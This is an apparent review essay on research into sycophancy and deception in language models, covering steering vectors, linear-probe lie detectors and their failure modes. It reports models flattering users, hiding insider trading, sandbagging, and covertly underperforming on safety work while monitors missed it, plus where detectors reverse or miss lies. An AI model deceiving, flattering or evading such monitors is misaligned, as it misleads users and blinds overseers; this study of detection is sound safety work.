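| Model | Direction added or removed | Change in target | Side effect | Selective layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 | 54% |
| | Genuine agreement | 8.67 | 0.40 | 31% |
| | Praise | 9.34 | 0.42 | 35% |
| Qwen3 4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.40 | 1.51 | 25% |
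| | Genuine agreement | 4.13 | 0.24 | 17% |
| | Praise | 3.86 | 0.00 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.09 | 0.55 | 41% |
| | Genuine agreement | 7.55 | 2.20 | 28% |
| | Praise | 38.75 | 7.89 | 63% |

In every model, steering along each direction was selective at some layers. This is good evidence against a single internal "sycophancy" mechanism that controls all three behaviours.

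The separation was less clean on harder questions. On a set of common misconceptions, steering sycophantic agreement in Qwen3 30B changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as the others, but the ratio for genuine agreement was 2.9, just below the threshold for selectivity. In conversations where a user kept pressing a false belief, steering along the sycophantic direction made the model yield 0.26 turns sooner, compared with 0.02 for the genuine-agreement direction. But the two directions increased the number of times the model changed position by similar amounts (0.14 and 0.10).

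Vennemeyer and colleagues also note that they had no realistic benchmark for praise, so their evidence on praise rests on compliments they inserted themselves, and that they used only linear methods at one site in the network. Another limit matters more for planning a mitigation: the unsteered model almost never agreed with false claims in the main experiments, so the researchers steered sycophantic agreement and praise upwards. They found that adding false agreement adds little praise, but a developer wants to know whether removing false agreement from a model that has plenty of both would also remove the praise.

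*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found less separation between good and bad agreement. Its steering direction, also a difference between averages, captured agreement in general, so suppressing sycophancy made the model agree less with correct statements too. The size of this side effect depended on the prompt's wording. Steering reduced correct agreement on hard facts by only 3% with casual wording, which produced sycophantic agreement 93% of the time, but by 30% with neutral wording, which produced sycophantic agreement only 5% of the time. Testing the fix only on prompts that often produce sycophancy would therefore have missed most of the harm.

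### Facts and opinions in two models

Agreement may take more than one form inside a model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, compared giving in on facts with giving in on opinions. In each conversation, the assistant had already corrected a false claim or resisted a strong opinion. The user then objected without giving a reason, for example "That's incorrect, and I'm sure of it," and the researchers recorded whether the model gave in.

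They trained linear probes and built steering vectors on each subtype, then tested them on both subtypes to produce a transfer matrix for each model. The first two rows give AUROC, and the last two give the largest change in the sycophancy rate, in percentage points.

| | Gemma 3 12B, facts | Gemma 3 12B, opinions | Llama 3.1 8B, facts | Llama 3.1 8B, opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on facts | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
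| Probe trained on opinions | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Steering vector from facts | 68 | 82 | 22 | 19 |
| Steering vector from opinions | 64 | 80 | 11 | 59 |

In Gemma, a vector built on one subtype worked about as well on the other, but in Llama much of the effect disappeared. The claim that "steering against factual sycophancy also reduces opinion sycophancy" could therefore be fair for Gemma but misleading for Llama, even with the same method and data-collection procedure.

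Some of Gemma's transfer may come from stock phrases. A simple classifier that used only the words in Gemma's responses reached an AUROC of 0.97 on facts and 0.91 on opinions, almost as good as the probes. If Gemma's responses include "You're absolutely right" whenever it defers to the user, a probe could learn to recognise that phrase rather than a shared cause. The same classifier scored somewhat lower on Llama, at 0.88 and 0.84.

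The two subtypes occurred at different rates, even though they shared a direction. Excluding unclear replies, Gemma gave way on 74% of the factual prompts and 26% of the opinion prompts, while Llama gave way on 34% and 44%, respectively.

### Three modes that the researchers induced

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divided sycophancy by apparent motive. They gave Gemma 2 9B system prompts describing three personalities: one that agrees out of warmth, one that flatters to win approval, and one that agrees to avoid conflict. They ran each personality and a neutral version through 948 situations involving social pressure, then subtracted the neutral version's activations to isolate what the personality had changed.

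From layer 14 onwards, linear probes identified the personality with 100% accuracy, while a language model that read the written responses assigned only 57.8% to the right condition. But the researchers had created the three modes with prompts, and a model that reads three different personality descriptions can be expected to have different activations. Jain and colleagues therefore also tested situations without any personality prompt, in which only the type of pressure varied. New probes reached 96.7%, though Jain and colleagues acknowledge that such probes may be picking up regularities in the text of the situations. Probes trained on one setup and tested on the other reached at most 81.7%, after a correction for the overall shift that the prompts caused.

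They also found that all three modes share a dominant direction and differ only in smaller components. The design may have contributed to this too, because all three personality descriptions included high flexibility, meaning a willingness to accommodate others.

The most useful result for mitigation is that adding a direction can produce a behaviour even though removing it may not stop that behaviour. Adding the directions for approval-seeking to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the change in behaviour, but removing each mode's directions from a sycophantic run had less than 7% of the effect of disabling the whole layer. The model apparently carried the same information elsewhere. Jain and colleagues used a single model and have not yet tried to steer it from one mode to another.

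### What separability proves about a fix

A fix for one subtype of sycophancy can still help with another, despite what these experiments might suggest. In Baez and colleagues' results for Gemma, a probe distinguished factual from opinion sycophancy perfectly (AUROC 1.00), yet steering transferred almost completely from one to the other. Being able to tell two failures apart is therefore weak evidence of whether one intervention will change both.

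Selective steering is stronger evidence because it shows that someone can change one behaviour without changing another. But other fixes may be less selective. Suppose that agreement and praise lie along two directions at right angles, and a developer builds a steering vector from examples that mix them equally. The vector will point halfway between the two, so subtracting one unit of it will move the model back about 0.7 units along each. Vennemeyer and colleagues use this kind of overlap to explain why earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" without separating its parts.

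Baez and colleagues tested a mixed vector on Llama, the model with more distinct subtypes. The vector's lowest rates without too many unclear replies were 11% for factual sycophancy and 14% for opinion sycophancy. Using two separate vectors lowered the rates to 9% and 7%. Separate treatment worked better, particularly for opinions, but the mixed vector, which was built from examples of both subtypes, already achieved most of the reduction.

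Two behaviours with separate internal directions could also have a common origin in training. In Ye and colleagues' survey, 88.7% of experts agreed that learning from human preferences is the primary cause of sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues found some support for this in public preference data on advice. Preferred responses were more indirect, and 38% of them validated the user, compared with 33% of rejected responses. But the two groups didn't differ significantly in accepting the user's framing, so learning from human preferences may not explain why models accept bad assumptions.

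*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed open models through training and found that sycophancy was well established before preference training began. Preference training often had little or no effect on benchmark scores. The most sycophantic training data came from supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example responses. If these findings hold for other models, a developer who corrects only the preference data will leave much of the sycophancy in place, whatever its subtype.

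### Fixes tested by dimension

Cheng and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on transfer between social subtypes. They fine-tuned Llama 8B separately to reduce validation, indirectness and framing, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They also tested Llama models that other researchers had adjusted for truthfulness using inference-time intervention (ITI), which shifts some of a model's internal activations. The table shows scores on Reddit posts in which readers blamed the writer. A score of 0 means the model shows the behaviour as often as people do.

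| Model | Validation | Indirectness | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no fix | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| DPO against validation | −0.03 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| DPO against indirectness | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| DPO against framing | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| DPO against all three | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| ITI for truthfulness | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Llama 70B, no fix | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| ITI for truthfulness | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

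The DPO models were tested only on posts held back from training, so comparisons with the unmodified model are approximate. Training against validation brought validation down to the human level and more than halved indirectness. Training against indirectness also reduced validation. Training against framing, however, did not reduce framing, and the resulting model did worse on framing than the other three DPO models, including those trained against validation or indirectness. The best fix for a subtype is therefore not always the one aimed at it.

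The spillover may come from the training data rather than from a shared cause of validation and indirectness. To train against validation, Cheng and colleagues paired validating responses with non-validating ones, but they didn't require the two to match in other respects. If the non-validating responses also tended to be blunter, the model would have learned bluntness directly from them.

The model trained against all three behaviours scored 0.00 for moral sycophancy, but it usually failed to give the required verdict, so the score is weak evidence that the training eliminated the behaviour. The model trained against indirectness did give verdicts, and it told both parties they were not in the wrong in 75% of cases, compared with 68% for the unmodified model.

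Changes to the prompt also had uneven effects. Cheng and colleagues told GPT-4o to show less of each behaviour when appropriate. On the same Reddit posts, the instruction about framing lowered its score for accepting the user's framing from 0.34 to −0.43, meaning it challenged users far more often than people did. But the instruction about validation raised its validation score from 0.76 to 0.92. Rewriting the posts in the third person cut the validation score to 0.32 but raised the framing score slightly, to 0.41. GPT-5, which OpenAI had announced as less sycophantic, accepted users' assumptions more often than any other model tested on a separate set of assumption-laden statements from the Reddit forum r/Advice.

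The ITI models are the closest thing to a test of whether a fix for agreement also reduces validation, because earlier work had found that they gave in less on factual questions. Validation of the Reddit writers fell only from 0.58 to 0.49 in the 8B model, but from 0.51 to 0.12 in the 70B model. The 70B model's validation score also fell on ordinary requests for advice, from 0.56 to 0.18, but its acceptance of loaded assumptions rose from 0.31 to 0.40 on the r/Advice statements. Cheng and colleagues conclude that existing fixes for factual sycophancy do not effectively address social sycophancy. This fits the 8B model and the framing results, but not the large drop in validation in the 70B model.

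Changes in warmth can also transfer to agreement. Ye and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained models to be warmer and more empathetic. They found that the models became substantially more sycophantic, especially when users expressed vulnerability. A developer who means to adjust only a model's tone may therefore also change how it handles facts.

Ye and colleagues write in their abstract that, when people use one word for different behaviours, "mitigation strategies fail to transfer". In their introduction, they write more cautiously that fixes for agreement "may not address" praise. The evidence supports only the more cautious claim. Truthfulness tuning did reduce validation in one large model, and none of these experiments reduced a model's agreement with false claims and then measured whether it still praised bad work.

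## Deception: lies, omissions and concealment

Deception can be harder to see in a transcript than sycophancy, which is often visible because the model repeats the user's claim or praises the user's work. A misleading reply may contain no false statement, and a lie may match an honest answer word for word. Shi and colleagues define deception without reference to intent. They classify misleading outputs by how they mislead, what they mislead people about and whether they serve a goal.

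Suppose a buyer asks a car dealer's chatbot whether a car has ever been in an accident, and the chatbot's records show that it has. If the chatbot answers "No", that is fabrication. If it talks about the mileage and the price but doesn't mention the accident, that is omission. If it replies that the car passed its last inspection without a fault, that may be true, but it will probably mislead the buyer. Shi and colleagues call such cases pragmatic distortion. A fact-checking tool would catch only the "No". Training the chatbot to avoid false statements might make it change the subject more often instead.

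Shi and colleagues coded 50 benchmarks in this way. They report that all of them test fabrication, although their own coding lists AbstentionBench, which tests whether models decline unanswerable questions, under omission only. They also report that 18% test omission and that three touch on pragmatic distortion without making it their main subject. One of the three is *ELEPHANT*, because a model can mislead users by accepting their framing. Topics are covered just as unevenly, with 21 benchmarks dealing with claims about the world and only three with claims about sources. A developer who reports less deception based on such tests has therefore mostly measured fabrication.

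About 76% of the benchmarks concern deception of users, 16% deception of evaluators, and 6% deception of developers or the training process. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it.

### Whether deception requires intent

Researchers disagree about whether a misleading output must be intentional to count as deception. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment that most of them would accept as deception. A model managing a stock portfolio received a supposed email from its manager pressuring it to perform, as well as an insider tip. When the manager later asked about its trading, the model sometimes hid the tip, and its chain of thought included the words "I can't admit to acting on insider information".

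*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) imagines a system that could produce similar text without any plan. One coin flip decides whether the system says it trades on insider information, and another decides whether it says it admits this to the user. With fair coins, a quarter of its statements would describe a trade and a cover-up. The paper therefore reserves "deceit" for outputs that misrepresent what the system knows, where the system intends both to mislead the recipient and to achieve an objective.

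*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) explains a definition by Ward and colleagues in which intent depends only on choices and doesn't require a conscious wish. Suppose a model tells its manager that a trade was based on market research, and imagine that the manager would believe this whatever the model wrote. If an honest report would then serve the model just as well, the model lied to create the false belief, so the deception was intentional. If the model would still have a reason to prefer the false report, it didn't lie to create that belief. Misleading someone by accident doesn't count as deception under this definition.

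*AI Deception* (2025) does not require intent, but it does require the false belief to benefit the system. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception as a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate facts in order to create a belief that the model considers false. *Lessons from a Chimp* requires an attempt to mislead someone with untrue information, so misleading someone with true statements does not count as deception. The table applies each definition to two cases.

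| Definition | A model invents a citation because it knows no real one | A model reports its trade accurately but leaves out the tip, to avoid trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Deception | Deception |
| *AI Deception* | Only if the false belief benefits the system | Deception, if the silence pays off |
| *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* | Not deception | Deception |
| *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* | Not deception | Deception, if the report misrepresents what the model knows |
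| *Lessons from a Chimp* | Not deception | Not deception |

A tool that catches invented citations reduces deception as Shi and colleagues define it, but does nothing about deception under any definition that requires intent. A developer could therefore report either a lower deception rate or an unchanged one for the same model, depending on the definition.

A definition that requires intent covers fewer failures, so those failures more plausibly share a cause. Applying it also requires evidence beyond the text, as the coin flips show. Without that evidence, a developer could report finding no deception when it had only failed to establish intent.

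### A probe trained on instructed lies

Some researchers look for signs of intent in a model's activations. Much of this work builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how the method works:

1. Give the model one of two instructions: to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, or a deceptive one.
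2. Insert the same factual statement as the model's reply in both cases, for example one that begins "The blue whale is the".
3. Record the activations for each token of the reply except the last five. This cuts off the statement before it becomes clear whether it is true.
4. Train a linear probe to tell from these activations which instruction the model received.

The probe learns to distinguish a model instructed to deceive from one instructed to be honest, when both produce the same words. Its training examples don't include a model deciding to lie.

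Despite this simple training, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 in tests where a model hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on an evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. The behaviour in both tests was much more complicated than the training examples, so the result was good evidence of transfer. But the probe also flagged some completely honest responses. Later researchers found that probes of this kind often flag fiction and role-play, which suggests that they partly detect departures from plain factual speech.

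### The same method on ten datasets

Natarajan and colleagues tested the standard probe on ten datasets with Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. They also trained probes with other pairs of instructions. Some reworded the contrast between honesty and dishonesty, and others targeted one of 16 kinds of deception from a 1991 book, including bluffing, concealment, forgery and white lies. In the concealment pair, one instruction was to be transparent about the basis for claims, and the other was to hide how the model knew things.

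The standard probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, picked using a small validation set, reached 0.721. Choosing the best targeted probe for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797. The table shows the mean and five of the ten datasets. MASK is a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they believe.

| Dataset | Standard probe | Best targeted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game (the model tries to convince a user of a falsehood) | 0.984 | 0.985 |
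| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, repeating an earlier lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, lies about known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| **Mean of all ten** | **0.689** | **0.797** |

A developer who tested the standard probe only on the Convincing Game could report near-perfect deception detection, but the same probe did worse than guessing on MASK's lies about known facts. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about a software problem before two crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may classify honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

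Summary figures can also make matching seem to help more evenly than it does. Natarajan and colleagues report a 20.5% advantage for matched probes, which appears to be the average of the ten relative gains. The mean AUROC rose by about 16%. Lies about known facts had a relative gain of 86.3%, which accounts for 8.6 of the 20.5 percentage points.

### How much does matching help?

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organisations should choose probes to match the deception they fear most. Their average of 0.797 is weak support for this, because they chose the probe for each dataset after seeing every probe's score on it. The best of many probes will score well partly by luck. If 16 unrelated probes were all guessing on a set of about 200 responses, the best would score about 0.57 on average. The real probes resemble one another, so luck would add less than this. It could hardly explain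 a rise from 0.374 to 0.697, though it could explain a good part of the smaller gains.

The comparison with the best single probe also favors the targeted probes. Natarajan and colleagues chose the single probe using 150 examples from only three of the datasets, but chose the targeted probes using the test data. Some of the gap between 0.721 and 0.797 therefore comes from how the probes were selected rather than from differences between kinds of deception.

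They ran two checks that reduce this problem. In one, they chose the best targeted probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. It came first again in 45% of trials, compared with about 6% by chance, so the rankings are fairly stable. But this check requires labelled lies from the same dataset, and anyone who has those can do better by training a probe on them directly. Probes trained that way scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets.

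The other check is closer to a developer's situation. Natarajan and colleagues had a model produce honest and deceptive responses for each of the 16 kinds of deception, then tested every probe on every kind. The matching probe ranked in the top three in eight of the 16 cases. Chance alone would produce about three such cases, so matching helps, but in the other eight at least three other probes did better. The matching probe beat the standard one in 12 cases. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97. The 16 names probably describe fewer internal differences, and Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may partly share a general signal of deceptive intent.

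It is less certain that the signal is intent. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of factual statements explained only 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues infer that the probes detect intent rather than content. The result makes it unlikely that the probes track a statement's subject, but pairs of instructions also differ in tone, length and the character they assign to the model, and a probe could respond to any of these.

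The results don't clearly show that the original probe fails on new kinds of lies, because the model changed as well. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, which is almost eight times as large as Gemma 2 9B. Their probe scored above 0.96 on sandbagging, while the standard probe on Gemma scored 0.518. The behaviour is the same, so the drop must come from something else, such as the model, the layer or the way each model sandbags. Natarajan and colleagues repeated their analysis of the 2,000 probes on Llama and got nearly the same result, but they didn't repeat their comparison of deception types.

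### A detector that points the wrong way

An AUROC of 0.374 is below chance, and some detectors score much lower. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model, using mainly fabrications. They tested the probes on four parts of Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that models told in different situations. The table gives results for a standard linear probe at two depths, about 20% and 66% of the way through the model's layers.

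| What the model lies about | AUROC at 20% depth | AUROC at 66% depth |
|---|---|---|
| Itself, after an instruction to convince the user | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender, which it must keep secret | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question | 0.14 | 0.13 |

In the last row, a response counts as a lie if the model claims not to know an answer it has shown elsewhere that it knows. The probe's AUROC is 0.13, which means it scores a random honest response as more suspicious than a random lie about 87% of the time. An investigator who started with the most suspicious responses would mostly read honest ones. At the usual cutoff, the probe caught no more than 1% of these lies.

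A reversed detector is still informative. An owner who knew it was reversed could flip its scores and get an AUROC of 0.87. But flipping would also turn the 0.84 in the first row into 0.16, so the owner would have to know which kind of lie to expect. Averaging also hides the problem, because a detector that scores 0.87 on half of all lies and 0.13 on the other half averages 0.50 and looks as though it detects nothing.

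Moustafa and colleagues call this "anti-transfer" and conclude that the model's internal representation of a direct fabrication is the inverse of its representation of a false denial under safety pressure. The reversal is fairly robust. Five probe designs, including some that are not simple linear classifiers, scored between 0.12 and 0.19 on the false denials, and Liars' Bench had reported an AUROC of 0.12 with Llama. The reversal was milder on a second model, Gemma 2 27B, where a linear probe trained on a mixture of lies scored 0.35.

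The explanation for the reversal is less certain. Moustafa and colleagues write in their limitations section that the gap between their synthetic training data and the complex test prompts probably contributes to it. The training lies were direct and had little context, whereas the test prompts combined hazardous questions with instructions about how to answer. This difference could therefore reverse a probe even if the model has no inverted representation of lying.

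Adding more kinds of lies to the training data did not solve the problem. Moustafa and colleagues also trained probes with one kind of extra data (fabrications, omissions or exaggerations), with a mixture of all three, and with none. Adding omissions worked best for false denials at both depths, which makes sense because both involve withholding something. The mixture was not the best choice for any of the four tests. They did not check whether these differences were statistically significant.

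### When a lie and an honest answer share the same words

Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, offer a simpler reason why detectors go wrong on denials of knowledge. Among Llama 3.3 70B's responses to the hazardous questions, 125 of the 139 lies deny knowing the answer, but only 135 of the 2,000 honest responses do. A rule that flagged every denial would therefore reach an AUROC of about 0.92 without using the model's internals. A probe that happened to give denials low scores would score almost as far below 0.5, even if it had learned nothing about lying, inverted or otherwise.

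The reversal also depends on which layer the probe reads. Al Zami and colleagues compared the published Liars' Bench probe, which uses layer 20 of Llama, with a probe built the same way at layer 40, the middle of the model. They also tested a "persona direction", which they built without labelled lies. They had the model play deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor and a witness who feigns amnesia, and honest roles, such as a fact-checker, then took the difference between the average activations for the two groups.

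| Kind of lie | Probe at layer 20 | Probe at layer 40 | Persona direction at layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of a falsehood | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Hiding insider trading | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| False answers on instruction | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| **Mean** | **0.68** | **0.78** | **0.90** |

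Moving the probe to layer 40 fixed the reversal on denials but created another on insider trading. A developer who chose the layer by testing only on denials would have greatly improved that result while ruining the probe's ability to detect a different and possibly more serious lie. Each reversal appears at one layer and disappears at the other, so neither can be a fixed property of the kind of lie.

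The persona direction is evidence that one detector can cover several kinds of lies. On Llama, it ranked lies above honest answers in all five tests. It also worked well on Gemma 3 27B, with a mean of 0.90 across its datasets, and fairly well on Mistral, at 0.76, but it failed on Qwen2.5 72B, at 0.44. Al Zami and colleagues designed ten of the roles after seeing an earlier version fail on denials, so the denials were not an independent test. About one in six comparable additions of random roles improved a random direction by at least as much.

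The layer 40 probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on denials of hazardous knowledge, but it caught none of the 139 lies at a cutoff that flagged 1% of ordinary replies. The persona direction caught 47% of lies on average, with the cutoff set separately for each dataset to flag 1% of that dataset's honest answers.

To test how much of the signal came from wording, Al Zami and colleagues selected the cases where Llama replied exactly "I do not know the answer." The model knew the answer in 78 of these cases and did not in the other 112. The persona direction's AUROC fell to 0.72, within the range of random directions (up to 0.73), so its earlier success on denials had mostly come from detecting that the reply was a denial. The layer 40 probe did somewhat better, at 0.78.

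They then built a "knowledge direction" for this lie. They asked the model 60 questions it could answer and 60 that nobody could answer, such as unrecorded details about real places, and inserted the same denial as the model's reply to each one. The direction is the difference in average activations between the two sets, so it cannot depend on the words of the reply. It scored 0.79 on the identical Llama replies and 0.84 on a similar set from Mistral. It barely beat the random directions on Qwen and did not beat them on Gemma, where they had only 34 lies. The lies and the honest denials still answered different questions, so the direction may partly reflect the questions rather than what the model knows.

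For some models, this direction did not work well on other lies. On Gemma, for instance, it scored 0.28 when the model was instructed to give false answers, which is another reversal. A developer could reasonably describe it as a detector of false denials for Llama and Mistral, but calling it a "lie detector" would overstate what it detects.

### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Researchers trained most of these probes using models they had told to deceive, but a deployed model may deceive without being told to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two kinds of deception in Llama 3.1 70B. In the spontaneous scenarios, the model had access to a fact and had an incentive to hide or misstate it, but was not told to do so. A smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, then classified each response as honest, a fabrication or an omission.

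The detectors transferred in both directions, though not equally well:

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous deception | Spontaneous deception | 0.981 |
| Spontaneous deception | Instructed deception | 0.999 |
| Instructed deception | Spontaneous deception | 0.918 |

The 0.918 result supports Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' approach, since a probe trained only on instructed deception still ranked most spontaneous cases correctly. But it is the best result among the token positions Luikham tried, so a developer who had to choose the position in advance might do worse. If examples of spontaneous deception are available, they seem to be better training data than instructed ones.

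Performance was much worse when the detector had to identify the subtype. Luikham trained a classifier on instructed examples to sort responses into fabrication, omission and honesty. On spontaneous responses, it correctly identified 99.5% of the honest ones but only 16.4% of the fabrications and 39.3% of the omissions. Random guessing would get a third of each right. In the reverse direction, a classifier trained on spontaneous examples correctly identified at least 92% of each class of instructed responses. Classifiers using the same activations can therefore detect deception well but identify its subtype poorly, which matters to a developer who wants to choose a remedy by subtype.

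Steering showed the opposite asymmetry. Luikham computed a direction from each kind of deception and subtracted it while the model responded to spontaneous scenarios in which it had fabricated something. Subtracting the direction from instructed deception made the model honest in 28 of 29 scenarios (96.6%), compared with 25 (86.2%) for the direction from spontaneous deception and 35% for random directions. The difference between the first two could easily be chance, but both did much better than random directions.

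This is direct evidence that an intervention built on instructed lies can reduce uninstructed ones. It does not show whether the intervention would also reduce omissions, because these tests used a fabrication direction against fabrications. The study also tested only one model, and another language model wrote the scenarios. In a check of 120 responses, GPT-4.1 mini agreed with a human rater on 85% of fabrication labels and 82% of omission labels. It sometimes labelled responses as omissions just for leaving out details the user had not asked for.

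### Evidence for a shared signature

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) makes the broadest case for a common signature of deception. It starts with a useful comparison between a model that gives a wrong answer despite having learned the right one and a model that has learned only the wrong one. Since both models answer wrongly, the wrong answer can't explain any difference in their activations.

The measure is called residual rank. A mathematical procedure breaks a reply's activations into patterns and gives each one a strength, σ. Residual rank is the share of the total strength that remains after removing the eight strongest patterns:

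Residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (sum of all σ)

If the strengths add up to 100 and the first eight add up to 80, the residual rank is 0.20. A higher value means the activations are harder to summarise in a few patterns, which Nyoma interprets as conflict between the model's knowledge and its output.

In two sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, residual rank was more than twice as high for the version that had learned the right answer (0.165 and 0.178) as for the version that had not (0.077 and 0.078). But the first version lied only when the prompt included a trigger word, and the second version's prompts had no such word, so the trigger itself may explain part of the gap.

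Nyoma also tested ordinary chat models with up to 7 billion parameters. Given a lie and an honest answer to the same question, residual rank picked out the lie every time. This held when the model invented its own falsehood to win a bluffing game, and when it was instructed to make the lie sound natural. Those experiments weaken the objection that the method only recognises falsehoods supplied by the researcher, although the models still received an instruction to deceive.

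A separate set of experiments used linear probes. To compare models with different internal structures, Nyoma described each activation by how similar it was to the activations for 48 neutral prompts. The probes then transferred well across several changes:

| Change between training and testing | AUROC |
|---|---|
| A different family of models | 0.933 on average |
| A different family and a different way of eliciting lies | 0.821 on average |
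| From English to Russian, Chinese, Spanish or German | 1.000 in each language |

The models in these tests had only 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and the language test used a single model and facts about capital cities. Prompts that asked for lies were longer than prompts that asked for the truth, so Nyoma padded the honest prompts to equal length and repeated the comparisons. Transfer between languages persisted, as did transfer between two of the model families, but some results with the third, Phi-3, collapsed or reversed. The score of a probe from Qwen on Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to almost 0. Phi-3 reacted unusually strongly to the padding, so it is unclear whether the original result depended on length or the padding distorted the test.

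*Rift* is therefore good evidence that a detector of instructed false statements can work in a new language, and weaker evidence that it can work on a new model. Every lie in these experiments was a false answer to a factual question, so the results cover only transfer within what Shi and colleagues call fabrication. They leave open whether the detectors would flag an omission or a misleading truth.

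Steering Qwen2.5 1.5B gave different results from steering the larger Llama model. Adding the deception direction produced incoherent text rather than plausible lies, and subtracting it failed to restore the truth in any of eight cases. Nyoma concludes that deception in these models can be detected but not steered. The difference from Luikham's results could come from model size or from the prompts, and no experiment so far has separated the two.

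Two kinds of lies may have something in common even when probes transfer poorly between them. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, in Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any of five types of truth worked well on the others. Probes trained on sycophantic lies did not, and one trained on another kind of lie scored about 0.28. But a probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one, so a direction that works for all of them exists, though training on a narrow dataset may not find it. Sycophantic lies were also closer to the other types in models before post-training, so post-training may have moved them apart.

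That combined probe was trained on examples from every domain it was tested on, so its results could not show how it would handle an unfamiliar kind of lie. Al Zami and colleagues come closer to testing this by training probes on five datasets and testing them on a sixth. These pooled probes averaged 0.850, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on a single dataset, so training on more kinds of lies did help with new ones. But the pooled average obscures much weaker performance on denials of hazardous knowledge, and rises to 0.915 when they are excluded.

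## When a fix does carry across subtypes

Training a detector on several kinds of lies can help it catch an unfamiliar kind, which is one reason not to give up on broad labels. If several failures share a cause, a fix for that cause should also reduce failures nobody has thought to test. Developers can't list every way a model might flatter or mislead people, so they need some broad fixes like this. But they can easily mistake a narrow fix for a broad one, because a narrow fix may also do well on new tests that closely resemble its training data.

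### New topics and new subtypes

Suppose a developer trains a model to keep its correct answer about rice harvests when a user objects. The fix has transferred to a new topic if the model also keeps a correct answer about medicine, and to a new subtype if it stops overpraising poems. If the training data and the new test fall in the same cell of the eight-cell taxonomy by Ye and colleagues, only the topic has changed. Topic transfer is valuable because users ask about many subjects, but it is weak evidence that the subtypes share a cause. The model may have learned one habit and applied it to different subjects.

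Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a fix of this kind. The company took about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude for personal advice and sorted them into nine domains. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was also higher when users pushed back (18%) than when they did not (9%). Anthropic collected ways people push back, such as giving a lot of one-sided detail, and built synthetic relationship conversations around them. In training, Claude wrote two responses to each conversation, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against its constitution, which sets out how the model should behave.

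Anthropic tested the new models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, as if the earlier replies were their own. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship advice, and Anthropic reports lower sycophancy across all the guidance domains.

This is transfer across topics, because people also push back in the other domains, in 15% of conversations on average, so the test repeated the situation that the training addressed with different subject matter. The test cannot establish transfer across subtypes, because the grader combined firmness under pressure, proportionate praise and frankness in one judgment. One example hints at subtype transfer, but it is a single conversation that compares two different models. When a user wanted an estimate of their intelligence based on their writing, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was excessively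 flattering, while the newer Mythos Preview declined.

Anthropic acknowledges it can't tell how much the new data contributed, because many things change between model generations and it had no version of the new models trained without that data. The test conversations may also favour the newer models. If some came from Opus 4.6, the test concentrated on that model's weak spots, and a model with different weak spots would look better even if it were just as sycophantic overall.

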